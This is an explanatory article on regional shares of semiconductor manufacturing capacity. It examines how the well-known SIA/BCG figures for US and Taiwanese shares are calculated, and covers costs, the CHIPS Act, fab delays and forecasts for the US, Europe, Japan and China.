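# Regional shares of semiconductor manufacturing capacity and leading-edge logic

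## How regional shares are counted, and what the two best-known figures measure

A country's share of semiconductor manufacturing capacity is the percentage of the world's chip-making capacity located on its territory. China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States together had 87% of that capacity in September 2025, according to *The chip landscape*, a study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Governments use such shares to judge how badly an earthquake, a blockade or an export ban could cut their supply of chips.

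The most commonly cited figure is that the US share of semiconductor manufacturing capacity fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2020, which comes from *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2020). The other widely cited figure, that Taiwan holds about 90% of the capacity for the most advanced processors, comes from a follow-up report (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2021). The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which lobbies for the US chip industry, and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) produced both reports jointly, and both reports argued for US government incentives. Each figure depends on a rule about what to count, and a small change in that rule can change the figure substantially.

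### Fabs, wafers and nodes

A fab is a factory that prints electronic circuits onto wafers, thin discs of silicon. Varas and colleagues estimate that this takes 400 to 1,400 steps and about 12 weeks, or up to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Other plants then cut the wafer into chips and package them. One wafer yields around a hundred large processors or hundreds of thousands of very simple parts. The industry sorts its products into logic chips, which compute; memory chips, which store data; and a mixed group of discrete and analog parts, which handle things like power and radio signals.

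Integrated device manufacturers, such as Intel, design chips and make them in their own fabs. Foundries make chips that other companies have designed. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose customers include "fabless" firms such as Nvidia, which own no fabs.

A node is a generation of manufacturing process, named in nanometres (nm). Smaller numbers mean newer processes and more transistors in the same area. The number once referred to the size of a transistor's gate but no longer does, and the OECD attributes the names below 14/16 nm partly to marketing. A threshold such as "below 10 nm" therefore sorts fabs by the manufacturers' own labels.

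### From a list of fabs to a percentage

The calculation starts from a list of fabs and their wafer starts per month, which the OECD defines as the maximum number of wafers a fab can process in a month. This is a ceiling, so a half-idle fab counts in full. Wafers come in several diameters, mainly 150, 200 and 300 mm (6, 8 and 12 inches), and analysts convert them by area. A 300 mm wafer has (300/200)² = 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm one. A fab that can start 40,000 wafers of 200 mm therefore counts as about 17,800 in 300 mm equivalents. The share is then:

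capacity share of a region = sum of [wafer starts × (diameter ÷ 300 mm)²] over the fabs in the region ÷ the same sum over all fabs in the world

Some publications use 200 mm equivalents instead. That multiplies every fab by 2.25 and leaves the shares as they were.

The formula ignores what is on the wafer, so a wafer of AI processors counts the same as a wafer of power switches, regardless of what the chips sell for or how many work. *Semiconductors*, by Macher, Mowery and Di Minin, lists total wafer area and installed equipment as alternative measures, and mentions one study that counted electrical functions, meaning memory bits and logic gates. Counting functions would favour regions with the newest fabs.

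Capacity is counted where the fab is located, regardless of who owns it. A TSMC fab in Arizona counts as American capacity, and an Intel fab in Ireland counts as European. This matters a great deal for the US. At the end of 2022, American companies owned capacity for 4.6 million wafers a month in 200 mm equivalents, but only 2.0 million of that was in the US, according to Knometa Research figures in SEMI's *More than half of American-owned IC fab capacity exists overseas* (2023). Varas and colleagues estimate that China was in the opposite position in 2020, with multinationals owning 75% of the capacity there. In the OECD data for 2025, however, domestic companies own most of the capacity in each of the five largest producers.

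The SIA/BCG series leaves out fabs that start fewer than 5,000 wafers a month and all capacity on wafers smaller than 200 mm. The OECD counts the smaller wafers and includes 145 research and pilot lines among its 1,433 fabs. Both rely on commercial databases whose entries are often educated guesses, and the OECD thinks the databases probably understate China's capacity.

### The American 37%, 12% and 10%

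In the SIA/BCG chart, the US has 37% of world capacity in 1990, 19% in 2000, 13% in 2010 and 12% in 2020. The website of NIST, the US standards agency, repeats the 37% and 12% figures as fact. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024) extends the series to 2022 and gives a US share of 10%.

| Region | 1990 | 2020 (estimate) | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
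| China | – | 15% | 24% |
| Taiwan | – | 22% | 18% |
| South Korea | – | 21% | 17% |
| Japan | 19% | 15% | 17% |
| United States | 37% | 12% | 10% |
| Europe | 44% | 9% | 8% |
| Others | – | 7% | 7% |

*Shares of world capacity on wafers of 200 mm and larger. The first two columns come from the 2020 report and the last from the 2024 report; rounding takes some totals to 101%.*

The last two columns do not show a trend. China appears to gain nine points of world capacity in two years, more than a country could add by building fabs. The totals behind the columns also differ. In 2020 Varas and colleagues equated 10 million additional wafers a month with growth of 56%, which puts existing capacity at about 18 million in 200 mm equivalents. Varadarajan and colleagues give the US 1.121 million 300 mm wafers in 2022. If that is 10% of the world total, the world had about 25 million in 200 mm equivalents.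 Capacity had been growing at about 5% a year, so a jump of some 40% in two years almost certainly reflects revised data. A separate count reported by eeNews Europe supports this reading, since it already has Taiwan at 18.8% in 2020. Some of the US decline from 12% to 10% may therefore reflect a change of database.

The long decline did not come from American fabs shutting down. US capacity grew by about 7.2% a year between 1990 and 2020, while world capacity grew by 11.4%. Compounded over thirty years, that is roughly an eightfold increase against a twenty-five-fold one, and the share follows:

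37% × (1.072 ÷ 1.114)³⁰ ≈ 12%

Slower American growth is a matter of costs and subsidies, but its timing is easier to establish because the same chart gives growth rates by decade. In the 1990s, US capacity grew by 12.8% a year and world capacity by 20.2%. The rates were 5.0% and 9.6% in the 2000s, and 4.0% and 4.9% in the 2010s. So the US had lost 18 of the 25 percentage points of world share by 2000, and its growth nearly matched the world's in the 2010s.

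The series is least reliable for the 1990s. The bar for 1990 includes only Europe, the US and Japan. South Korea is missing, though Samsung was already a large memory maker. Europe has more than twice the capacity of Japan, which is implausible given that Japanese companies sold about half of the world's chips at the time.

The cause is the cut-off at 200 mm. Wafers of that size were new in 1990, and most fabs still used 150 mm or smaller, so the 37% is the US share of capacity among a small group of early adopters. The 2024 methodology doesn't say how much 1990 capacity the cut-off excludes, but the growth rates allow a rough estimate of what remains. If 18 million wafers a month in 2020 is about 25 times the 1990 level, the 1990 total is about 700,000 wafers a month, which nine or ten fabs of the size in BCG's forecasts could process.

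It also means that the growth rates for the 1990s combine new capacity with switches from smaller to larger wafers. If a company replaced a 150 mm fab with a 200 mm one of the same capacity, world capacity would not change, but this series would record the company's capacity as rising from zero.

Varadarajan and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that leaving out small wafers "significantly influenced" the regional shares for the 1990s. In an endnote, however, they maintain that counts including wafers of 6 inches and below show substantially equivalent trends, with different percentages from year to year. They do not print those percentages, which a reader would need. The SIA's July 2020 leaflet, *U.S. Needs Greater Semiconductor Manufacturing Incentives*, labels the same fall from 37% to 12% as "300 mm manufacturing capacity". That label cannot be right for 1990, since volume production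 on 300 mm wafers began only around 2000.

Independent evidence supports the direction of the series and its end point. Macher and colleagues used wafer-start data from another supplier, Strategic Marketing Associates, and found that the North American and Japanese shares fell significantly between 1995 and 2003 while those of China, Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore rose. Semiconductor Digest published a count in which China had 14% of world capacity at the end of 2019 and had just overtaken North America, so a US share of 12% or 13% in 2020 looks about right. Neither source covers 1990, and the 37% for that year should not serve as a baseline for the US loss. The 19% for 2000 is a safer starting point, though small wafers will have distorted that too.

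### Taiwan's 90%

Varas and colleagues found in 2021 that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nm in 2019, and South Korea had the other 8%. Only 2% of the world's semiconductor capacity was below 10 nm that year, or very roughly 160,000 wafers of 300 mm a month.

Seven months earlier, largely the same team had written that Taiwan had 47% of advanced capacity and the US 28%. Other counts are in between. The research firm TrendForce counts processes at 16/14 nm and below as advanced. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* gives the firm's results for 2023 and a higher figure for processes that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. EUV machines print the finest patterns on a chip, and every process at 5 nm or below needs them.

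| Source | Year of data | What counts as advanced | Taiwan | South Korea | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varas and colleagues | 2019 | logic below 10 nm | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| Varas and colleagues | 2020 | 10 nm or below | 47% | not given | 28% |
| Varadarajan and colleagues | 2022 | logic below 10 nm | 69% | 31% | 0% |
| van Gerven | 2023 | 16/14 nm and newer | 68% | not given | 12% |
| van Gerven | 2023 | processes with EUV | 80% | not given | not given |

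The gap between 92% and 47% comes down to whether 10 nm itself is in or out. Suppose the world had 100 units of capacity below 10 nm, 92 of them in Taiwan. For those 92 to make up only 47% of a wider group, the group has to contain about 196 units, so there must be nearly as much capacity at exactly 10 nm as at everything newer. The American 28% would be 55 of those units. (This ignores the year between the two counts and assumes that Taiwan had nothing at 10 nm.)

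Those 55 units almost certainly belonged to Intel. Varas and colleagues name only Intel, Samsung and TSMC as able to make logic at 10 nm or below, and neither Samsung nor TSMC was running such a process in the US at the time. Intel's 10 nm process packed transistors about as densely as TSMC's 7 nm, and in 2021 Intel renamed an improved version "Intel 7". The line at 10 nm therefore separates two processes of similar quality because Intel used a larger number in its process name.

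The 47% figure better describes where in the world companies could make chips of that class. But Intel used its lines for its own processors, so a company with a chip design and no fab could not have bought wafers from Intel. For that company, 92% was close to the truth.

By 2022 Taiwan's share of capacity below 10 nm had fallen to 69%, and South Korea's was 31%. Taiwan's share could have fallen without any loss of capacity, because the category was so small in 2019 that a few new production lines in Korea could shift the shares by many percentage points. The change of data between the BCG reports may also have contributed.

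TrendForce's figures of 68% for Taiwan and 12% for the US probably count foundries and leave out most of what Intel makes for itself. If they covered all fabs, TrendForce's looser threshold should let in more American capacity, because in the 2021 report the US had 43% of logic capacity between 10 and 22 nm, compared with Taiwan's 28%. TrendForce's *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence* (2023) presents the figures as part of a survey of foundry capacity. TrendForce (2025) also puts Taiwan's share in 2021 at 53% of mature capacity and 71% of advanced capacity, which would be impossible as a share of all fabs when Taiwan had about a fifth of the world total.

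The OECD counts both kinds of company. For logic below 20 nm in September 2025, it puts Taiwan's capacity at 1.55 million wafers a month in 200 mm equivalents, the US's at 0.84 million and China's at 0.39 million. Taiwan has 56% of the total for these three, but its share of world capacity is lower because South Korea also has a good deal.

These figures don't show where the newest chips of 2026 are made, because "below 10 nm" now includes processes that are several generations old. The trade body SEMI expected world capacity at 7 nm and newer to reach 1.16 million wafers a month in 2026. An estimate relayed by TrendForce puts TSMC's 3 nm lines at about 150,000 of those in the first half of the year, which is roughly the world's entire capacity below 10 nm in 2019. TSMC's 3 nm capacity is due to reach 180,000 wafers a month by early in the fourth quarter.

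TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) describes 3 nm capacity as "currently dominated by TSMC" but gives no percentage for any country. TSMC has concentrated its 3 nm lines in Taiwan, so a Taiwanese share of around 90% at that node is a plausible inference rather than a measurement.

Even the inference is uncertain at 2 nm. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Intel makes them in Arizona and Samsung in South Korea. TSMC booked its first 2 nm revenue in the second quarter, and its volumes will probably overtake both rivals quickly, if they have not already. But the old figure does not apply to 2 nm, and a current one would require a new count of the fabs.

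### Why wafers, revenue and investment give different shares

A country's share of chip manufacturing can look large or small depending on whether one counts wafers, sales or spending on fabs. China had 26% of the world's foundry capacity in 2023, according to TrendForce. Its largest foundry, SMIC, had 5.3% of foundry revenue in 2025, as Focus Taiwan reported, and the next largest, Huahong, had under 3%. Most of the gap arises because Chinese foundries mainly sell wafers from older processes, which are cheap. Part of it arises because foreign companies run some of the fabs in China and book the sales elsewhere.

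TSMC, by contrast, has a larger share of foundry revenue than of wafers. It took 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to DRAMeXchange, while all the foundries in Taiwan together had 46% of foundry wafers in 2023. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC's revenue rose 2% from the third quarter even though it shipped slightly fewer wafers, because demand for 3 nm had raised its average price.

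Revenue shares also depend on how the market is defined. In *Foundry 2.0*, Zeng (2026) expects TSMC to have 44% of the market in 2026, using a wider definition that includes the manufacturing output of companies with their own fabs. This share is lower than the 72.5% figure only because the denominator is larger.

Sales figures credit a finished chip to the company that designed it. US companies consistently take 45% to 50% of world chip revenue, although the United States has only about an eighth of world capacity, because a processor that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan counts as an American sale. This matters more than it used to because fabless companies' share of industry revenue rose from 7.6% in 2000 to about a third in 2020, according to the WTO.

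The investment a fab requires depends on the price of its equipment. In the cost model of Varas and colleagues, a 5 nm logic fab costs about $20 billion and starts 35,000 wafers a month, while an analog fab using the same wafer size costs $5 billion and starts 40,000. The logic fab therefore costs around $570,000 per wafer of monthly capacity, compared with $125,000 for the analog fab. A country that invests in leading-edge logic gets few wafers for its money, so its share of capacity rises little. Varadarajan and colleagues project that the US will attract 28% of the world's spending on fabs between 2024 and 2032 but end up with 14% of the capacity.

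## Costs, subsidies and the projected shares of the US, Europe and Japan

A fab costs more to build and run in the United States than in East Asia, and in 2020 several Asian governments also covered a larger share of the cost than the US government did. Varas and colleagues estimated the difference in a report that year. Congress passed a large subsidy in 2022, and forecasts of a rising American share depend heavily on how many of the promised fabs start operating.

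### What a fab costs, and why the US costs more

BCG's model adds up what a company spends on a new fab over ten years and subtracts what governments contribute:

total cost of ownership = capital investment + ten years of operating costs − government incentives

Land, buildings and equipment for a 5 nm logic fab cost about $20 billion, and labour, materials, utilities and taxes cost about $10 billion. Incentives range from $5 billion to $11 billion depending on the country, so the company pays between $18 billion and $25 billion.

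On this measure, a US fab cost 25–30% more than the same fab in Taiwan or Singapore and about 50% more than one in China. Varas and colleagues attribute the gap to three causes.

| Cause | Part of the gap | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Government incentives | 40–70% | They covered 10–15% of the gross cost in the US and 25–30% in Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore |
| Labour and utilities | 15–40% | US labour cost 40% more than in Taiwan or Singapore, and up to twice as much as in China |
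| Capital costs | 15–20% | Construction costs vary by country |

Capital costs explain less of the cost difference between regions than one might expect, because about half of the investment goes on equipment, which a few suppliers sell at similar prices everywhere. US subsidies were not unusually low for a rich country, since Germany covered 10–15% of the gross cost and Japan about 15%.

These numbers call for caution because the SIA was lobbying for subsidies at the time, and the report also models what federal programmes of $20 billion and $50 billion would achieve. The report's ratings of how attractive each country is to chipmakers come from a survey of SIA members with six respondents. The cost estimates are BCG's own, and the report does not include the detailed inputs needed to recalculate them. The formula also leaves out construction delays and the proportion of chips that work,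 both of which can make a fab unprofitable.

TSMC's first fab in Arizona allows a partial check. G. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights estimated in March 2025 that TSMC spends less than 10% more to process a wafer there than in Taiwan. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip designer AMD, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona cost her company between 5% and 20% more. The City of Phoenix says the fab's yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, and Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the fab was contributing to TSMC's profits by mid-2026.

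Those premiums are well below 25–30%, but they fit the model better once incentives are taken into account. Suppose a US fab costs 100 and a Taiwanese one 78, a premium of 28%. If the US matched Taiwan's incentives, 40–70% of the 22-point gap would disappear, and the US fab would cost between 85 and 91, or 8–17% more than the Taiwanese fab. The comparison is loose, because Hutcheson's estimate covers only wafer processing and Su was describing a price that includes TSMC's profit. Still, the underlying American disadvantage appears to be around 10%, with subsidies accounting for most of the rest of the 2020 gap.

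### The CHIPS Act and the fabs it pays for

The CHIPS Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing incentives and created a 25% tax credit for investment in fabs and chipmaking equipment. Congress raised the credit to 35% in 2025.

For a large fab, the credit can be worth more than the grant. On BCG's $20 billion logic fab, it would be worth up to $5 billion at the old rate and $7 billion at the new 35% rate. If the US fab cost $25 billion after incentives in 2020, the top of BCG's range, the Taiwanese equivalent cost about $19.5 billion. The 35% credit alone could cover that $5.5 billion difference. Some spending will not qualify, and Taiwan and South Korea have also expanded their tax incentives. Even so, cost explains less about where companies build than it did in 2020.

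By the end of January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion for 40 projects, plus $5.5 billion in loans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). About 59% of the award money was for leading-edge logic. The largest packages, including loans, went to TSMC ($11.6 billion), Intel ($7.9 billion), Micron ($6.2 billion) and Samsung ($4.7 billion). Another 12 companies had signed preliminary agreements but still had no final award in June 2026.

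President Trump asked Congress to scrap the CHIPS Act in March 2025. Three months later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that awards of 4% or less of a project's value seemed more appropriate. TSMC and Micron brought their awards below 4% by promising to invest more, and Micron received another $275 million in the process. Samsung's award is still 12.8% of its planned investment. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no award that the government had publicly cut or withdrawn.

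Intel, however, no longer has to meet the construction milestones in its original award. The US government dropped them in August 2025, when it agreed to release $8.9 billion to the company in return for a 9.9% stake. The government thus gave up its main way to make Intel finish particular fabs, although the deal does discourage Intel from selling its manufacturing business.

| Project | Product | First planned start | Position by late 2026 |
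|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4 nm logic | 2024 | Volume production since late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3 nm logic | 2026 | Target of second half of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2 nm logic and A16, a later process | – | Target of the end of the decade |
| TSMC Arizona, fifth fab | not announced | – | Construction began on 4 December 2026 |
| Intel, Ohio | logic | 2025 | Under construction in June; opening planned for 2030 |
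| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | logic | 2024 | Start of production put back to 2025, then to 2026 |
| Micron, Clay, New York | memory | 2028 | Construction began in January; opening planned for the third quarter of 2030 |

*The TSMC rows follow GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) and the Congressional Research Service. The other rows follow the Congressional Research Service, except that Intel's 2025 date comes from its January 2022 announcement of the site, and Samsung's 2026 date from its preliminary CHIPS Act agreement of April 2024.*

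Companies gave several reasons for the delays. TSMC could not find enough workers to install equipment in its first fab, and Samsung and TSMC held back while they waited for federal money. Micron needed an environmental review because its site covers more than 200 acres of wetland, and local officials also blamed shortages of labour and supplies.

Customer demand seems to have mattered most for the recent changes, since subsidies can make an American fab affordable but don't bring it customers. Intel warned in July 2025 that it might cancel the Ohio fab if it found no more customers. Samsung's Taylor fab had no major outside customer until that month, when Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract. TSMC, which has more orders than it can fill, brought its second Arizona fab forward from 2028 to 2027. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said American clients had urged the company to speed up, as reported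 in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026).

TSMC's second Arizona fab also shows how slowly investment leads to chip production. The company finished the building in 2025, planned to start moving equipment in at the end of 2026, and expects volume production in the second half of 2027. TSMC has now committed $265 billion to Arizona, where it plans six logic fabs and several more that it announced in July 2026, but only one is making chips in volume.

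The tax credit is open only to projects that start construction before 31 December 2026. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab less than four weeks before that deadline. Unless Congress extends it, fabs started later will face a cost gap closer to that of 2020.

### The forecast of 14% by 2032

Varadarajan and colleagues forecast in 2024 that the US share of world capacity would rise from 10% in 2022 to 14% in 2032. They expected US capacity to grow by 203%, from 1.12 million to 3.39 million wafers a month, and world capacity by 108%. The new share follows from the two growth rates:

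10% × (3.03 ÷ 2.08) ≈ 14.6%

Since the published figure is 14%, the unrounded starting share was probably a little below 10%.

They estimate that the share would have fallen to 8% without the CHIPS Act, but nobody can observe that alternative. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper which found that chip companies began extra hiring around June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier bill. That suggests the prospect of subsidies influenced the companies, but it can't establish the size of the effect. In 2020, Varas and colleagues projected that a $50 billion programme would raise US capacity by 57% in a decade while world capacity grew by 56%, which would do little more than stop the decline in the US share.

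The US gets 28% of the forecast investment but only 14% of the capacity, partly because the capacity figure includes existing fabs. New capacity is a fairer comparison. The US would add about 2.3 million of the roughly 12 million wafers a month added worldwide, or around 19%. The remaining gap between 19% and 28% reflects the high price of advanced capacity. Nearly 70% of forecast fab investment worldwide goes to processes below 10 nm, and the US is expected to build a lot of that capacity.

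The forecast for world capacity looks about right so far. Growth of 108% over ten years is 7.6% a year, and SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) projects that 300 mm capacity will grow by 7% in 2026 and about 8% a year from 2027 to 2029. The forecast for US capacity requires growth of 11.7% a year. The research firm IDC expects US foundry capacity to grow by only 8.4% a year between 2025 and 2029, according to SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025). That figure leaves out memory and the fabs of companies like Texas Instruments, so it does not refute the forecast, but the US would need faster growth in those segments or much faster growth after 2029 to meet it.

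The US share of world spending on equipment for 300 mm fabs is also projected to rise, from about 12% in 2026 to 18% in 2029. These shares are calculated from a SEMI official's October 2026 forecast, reported in *미국, 반도체 제조 강국 복귀 가속…12인치 장비 지출 2배 이상으로 늘린다* (이, 2026), that US spending would rise from $18.1 billion to $40.6 billion over that period and world spending from about $149 billion to $227 billion. The US also accounts for three of the 20 new 300 mm fabs or lines due to start construction worldwide in 2026, and four of 18 in 2027.

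These percentages are not directly comparable with BCG's 28%, because SEMI counts only the equipment for 300 mm lines in a single year, while BCG counts all private investment in fabs from 2024 to 2032, including land and buildings. During a construction boom, a country spends heavily on buildings before it buys the equipment to fill them, and American buildings are expensive, so the US share of equipment spending should lag behind its share of total investment. Even so, an average of 28% over nine years would be hard to reach if the US share is 12% in the third year and 18% in the sixth. The US will most likely gain capacity share later than BCG expected, and BCG's projection of 14% by 2032 now looks optimistic.

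### The forecasts for advanced logic

The expected change is much larger for advanced logic. Varadarajan and colleagues project that the US share of capacity below 10 nm will rise from zero to 28% by 2032. The most prominent alternative is TrendForce's forecast in *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030* (2025) that the US would have 22% by 2030. TrendForce had raised its figure to 28% by December 2025.

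| Forecast | What it counts | US | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varadarajan and colleagues, 2022 to 2032 | logic below 10 nm, all companies | 0% to 28% | 69% to 47% | 31% to 9% |
| TrendForce, March 2025, 2021 to 2030 | advanced foundry capacity | 11% to 22% | 71% to 58% | 12% to 7% |
| TrendForce, December 2025, for 2030 | advanced capacity | 28% | 55% | not given |

The two 28% figures agree only by coincidence. TrendForce's forecast is for two years earlier, and its advanced category normally starts at 16/14 nm. That threshold is why SemiMedia (2025), using TrendForce's data, reported a US share of 11% for 2021, while BCG reported 0% for 2022. TrendForce's *TSMC Expands US Investment to US$165 Billion* (2025) confirms that the 22% covers only foundries.

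On the SEMI forecast mentioned earlier, world capacity at 7 nm and newer should be about 1.16 million wafers a month in 2026. A 28% share of that would be roughly 325,000 wafers a month, or nine fabs of the size in BCG's cost model, and the actual requirement will be higher because world capacity will keep growing. TSMC's planned fabs in Arizona, Intel's in Arizona and Ohio, and Samsung's in Texas could together provide that much, but only if nearly all of them are in full production by 2032. TrendForce's projection of 28% by 2030 looks even harder to reach. In March 2025 TrendForce expected TSMC's second and third Arizona fabs to start mass production between 2026 and 2028, but TSMC's current target for the third is the end of the decade.

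Taiwan stays well ahead of any other location in all three forecasts. Its capacity could still grow as its share falls, because the total would be much larger. President Trump said in July 2026 that the US could capture 50% of the world chip market. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replied that the US would never match the 16 fabs and packaging plants that TSMC was planning in Taiwan, according to ANI's *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (2026).

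### Europe's 20% target

The European Union wants 20% of world chip production by 2030. The target is measured by value and refers to "cutting-edge and sustainable" semiconductors, so Europe could not meet it simply by adding wafers. European fabs mainly produce chips for cars, industry and power control, and a wafer of those sells for far less than a wafer of advanced processors.

The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, concluded in April 2025 that Europe was very unlikely to reach its 20% target. It cited the European Commission's own forecast, in which the EU's share of the value chain rises from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030. The auditors calculated that Europe would have to roughly quadruple its production capacity to reach the target. They also found that the Commission controls only about 5% of the €86 billion that the European Chips Act of 2023 is supposed to mobilise,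 with most of the rest coming from national governments and companies.

In BCG's projections, Varadarajan and colleagues expected European wafer capacity to more than double between 2022 and 2032, but Europe's share of the world total to stay at 8% because other regions grow about as fast. In October 2025, SEMI forecast $374 billion of worldwide spending on 300 mm equipment from 2026 to 2028 (SEMI, 2025), with $14 billion, or under 4%, in Europe and the Middle East together (reproduced in AEI, 2025). This measure misses the many European fabs that use 200 mm wafers, but a region that buys so little new equipment is not on course for a fifth of world production.

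Intel's planned fabs in Magdeburg, Germany, were Europe's best chance of adding leading-edge capacity. The German government had offered about €10 billion in subsidies, and BCG listed the project among the investments behind its forecast that Europe would have 6% of logic capacity below 10 nm by 2032. Intel cancelled the project in July 2025, along with a packaging plant in Poland. The cancellation undermines BCG's forecast and leaves Intel's existing fab in Ireland as Europe's main source of leading-edge capacity. TSMC's joint venture in Dresden will make chips at 12 nm and older, mostly for carmakers and industrial companies.

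In September 2025, all 27 EU member states called for a successor law, the Chips Act 2.0. It may help Europe in the 2030s, but it comes too late for the 2030 target because some fabs take five years or more to bring into operation.

### Japan's return to logic

Japan starts from a stronger position, with 17% of world capacity in 2022, but most of that was for memory, image sensors and power chips. It had no capacity for logic between 10 and 22 nm. The government is trying to fix this with two very different projects.

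The safer one is JASM, a TSMC subsidiary in Kumamoto with Sony, Denso and Toyota as minority shareholders. Its first fab started volume production in December 2024 on 12 to 28 nm processes and has a planned capacity of 55,000 wafers a month. TSMC is building a second, leading-edge fab next to it. Japan has offered up to ¥1.2 trillion (roughly $8 billion) for the two fabs. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the first fab may have helped lead to the second by giving TSMC working relationships with local suppliers and partners, and that mature-node fabs might do the same in the US.

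Rapidus is a far riskier bet. The company, founded in 2022, aims to make 2 nm chips in Hokkaido without ever having mass-produced an older generation. The government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion by April 2025. Rapidus made its first working 2 nm transistors that July and planned volume production for 2027. It is still a long way from running a competitive fab, and it will have to win customers from TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which all have a head start.

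Varadarajan and colleagues forecast that Japan will have 5% of logic capacity below 10 nm by 2032. At 2026 volumes, that is about 58,000 wafers a month, which is more than one fab of the size in BCG's model could make. To reach that share, Japan probably needs both Rapidus and the second Kumamoto fab to succeed. IDC expects Japanese foundry capacity to grow by around 10% a year from 2025 to 2029, faster than in the US, Europe or Taiwan.

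None of this is likely to raise Japan's share of all capacity. BCG projects that the share will fall from 17% to 15% by 2032, even as Japan's wafer capacity grows by 86%. SEMI's 2025 forecast put 300 mm equipment spending in Japan at $32 billion for 2026 to 2028, or about 9% of the world total, which is too little to maintain a 17% share for long.

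## China's capacity at mature and advanced nodes

China's share of world chip-making capacity rose from about 2% in 2000 to 11% in 2010 and 15% in 2020, according to Varas and colleagues. The next figure in the SIA/BCG series, 24% for 2022, rests on revised data and so exaggerates the growth in those two years. But Varadarajan and colleagues also give growth rates from the newer data: between 2012 and 2022, capacity grew by 365% in China and by 81% worldwide. That puts China's share in 2012 at about 9%:

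24% × (1.81 ÷ 4.65) ≈ 9%

China's share therefore rose by about 15 percentage points in ten years, with both figures taken from the same dataset. In 2022 it had 33% of world capacity for logic at 28 nm and older, 6% between 10 and 22 nm, and none below 10 nm.

Subsidies explain much of the growth. Varas and colleagues estimated in 2020 that incentives could cover 30–40% of a Chinese fab's ten-year cost, more than in any other country they studied. Chipmakers in China could also lease equipment on favourable terms, borrow below market rates and sell shares to state funds that accepted low returns. Varadarajan and colleagues put these equity funds at $142 billion, including three rounds of the national "Big Fund". That figure is not comparable with the $39 billion of American grants, because the funds contain some private money and receive shares in return.

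Foreign companies also contributed to the growth, and still owned most of China's capacity in 2020. To get the best incentives, they often had to transfer technology. Varas and colleagues expected domestic firms to install more than 60% of the capacity yet to be built.

### Will China's share rise or fall?

Varadarajan and colleagues forecast that China's share of all capacity will fall from 24% in 2022 to 21% in 2032. Cambou (2025) reports in *The $500 billion fab race* that the research firm Yole Group expects the share to rise instead, from about 21% in mid-2025 to about 30% by 2030.

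Yole's forecast appeared in a report on foundries, but its figures seem to cover other chipmakers too. It gives South Korea and China 21% each, which makes sense only if Korea's memory fabs are included. The forecasts therefore differ mainly in their starting points and growth rates. BCG forecasts that Chinese capacity will grow by 86% in ten years, or 6.4% a year, against 7.6% for the world. For China to go from 21% to 30% in five years, its share would have to grow by about 7% a year. If world capacity grew at BCG's rate, Chinese capacity would need to grow by nearly 16% a year.

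BCG also forecasts that China will gain share in every class of logic. Its share will rise to 37% at 28 nm and older, and triple to 19% between 10 and 22 nm. Since the forecast still has China's total share falling, China must lose share in other products, such as memory, or world capacity must shift towards products in which China has a smaller share.

The evidence from 2026 favours Yole, at least on direction. BCG's forecast implies that China will add about 2.3 million 300 mm wafers a month of capacity between 2022 and 2032. Epoch AI, a research group, cites estimates that China could have 1.4 million wafers a month of capacity for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, by the end of 2030. That is about a million more than the country's largest DRAM maker was expected to have at the end of 2025, so DRAM alone could account for over 40% of the growth BCG's forecast implies.

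BCG also projected that China would account for no more than 13% of world investment in fabs from 2024 to 2032, while Cambou puts its share of equipment spending in 2025 at about 30%. Some of that equipment was probably stockpiled against future export controls, so capacity will not rise in proportion to spending. Even so, a fall in China's share of capacity to 21% looks unlikely, although reaching 30% by 2030 would require very fast growth.

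### Is the mature-node expansion overcapacity?

Varadarajan and colleagues warn that subsidised investment can create excess capacity in older chips, for which demand may be flat or falling. A company that has already paid for its equipment has good reason to keep producing when prices are low. State shareholders who accept poor returns may also finance new fabs when private investors would stop. Foreign competitors could then cancel their own projects, leaving carmakers and other manufacturers dependent on China.

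The counterargument is that China is building for its own customers. Varas and colleagues noted that a 24% share of capacity would roughly match Chinese device makers' share of world chip demand. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese foundries ran full, raised prices and made money at mature nodes in the first half of 2026, largely by selling to Chinese customers. SMIC, the largest of them, used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter and nearly tripled its profit, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that 90.8% of SMIC's revenue came from China in the third quarter.

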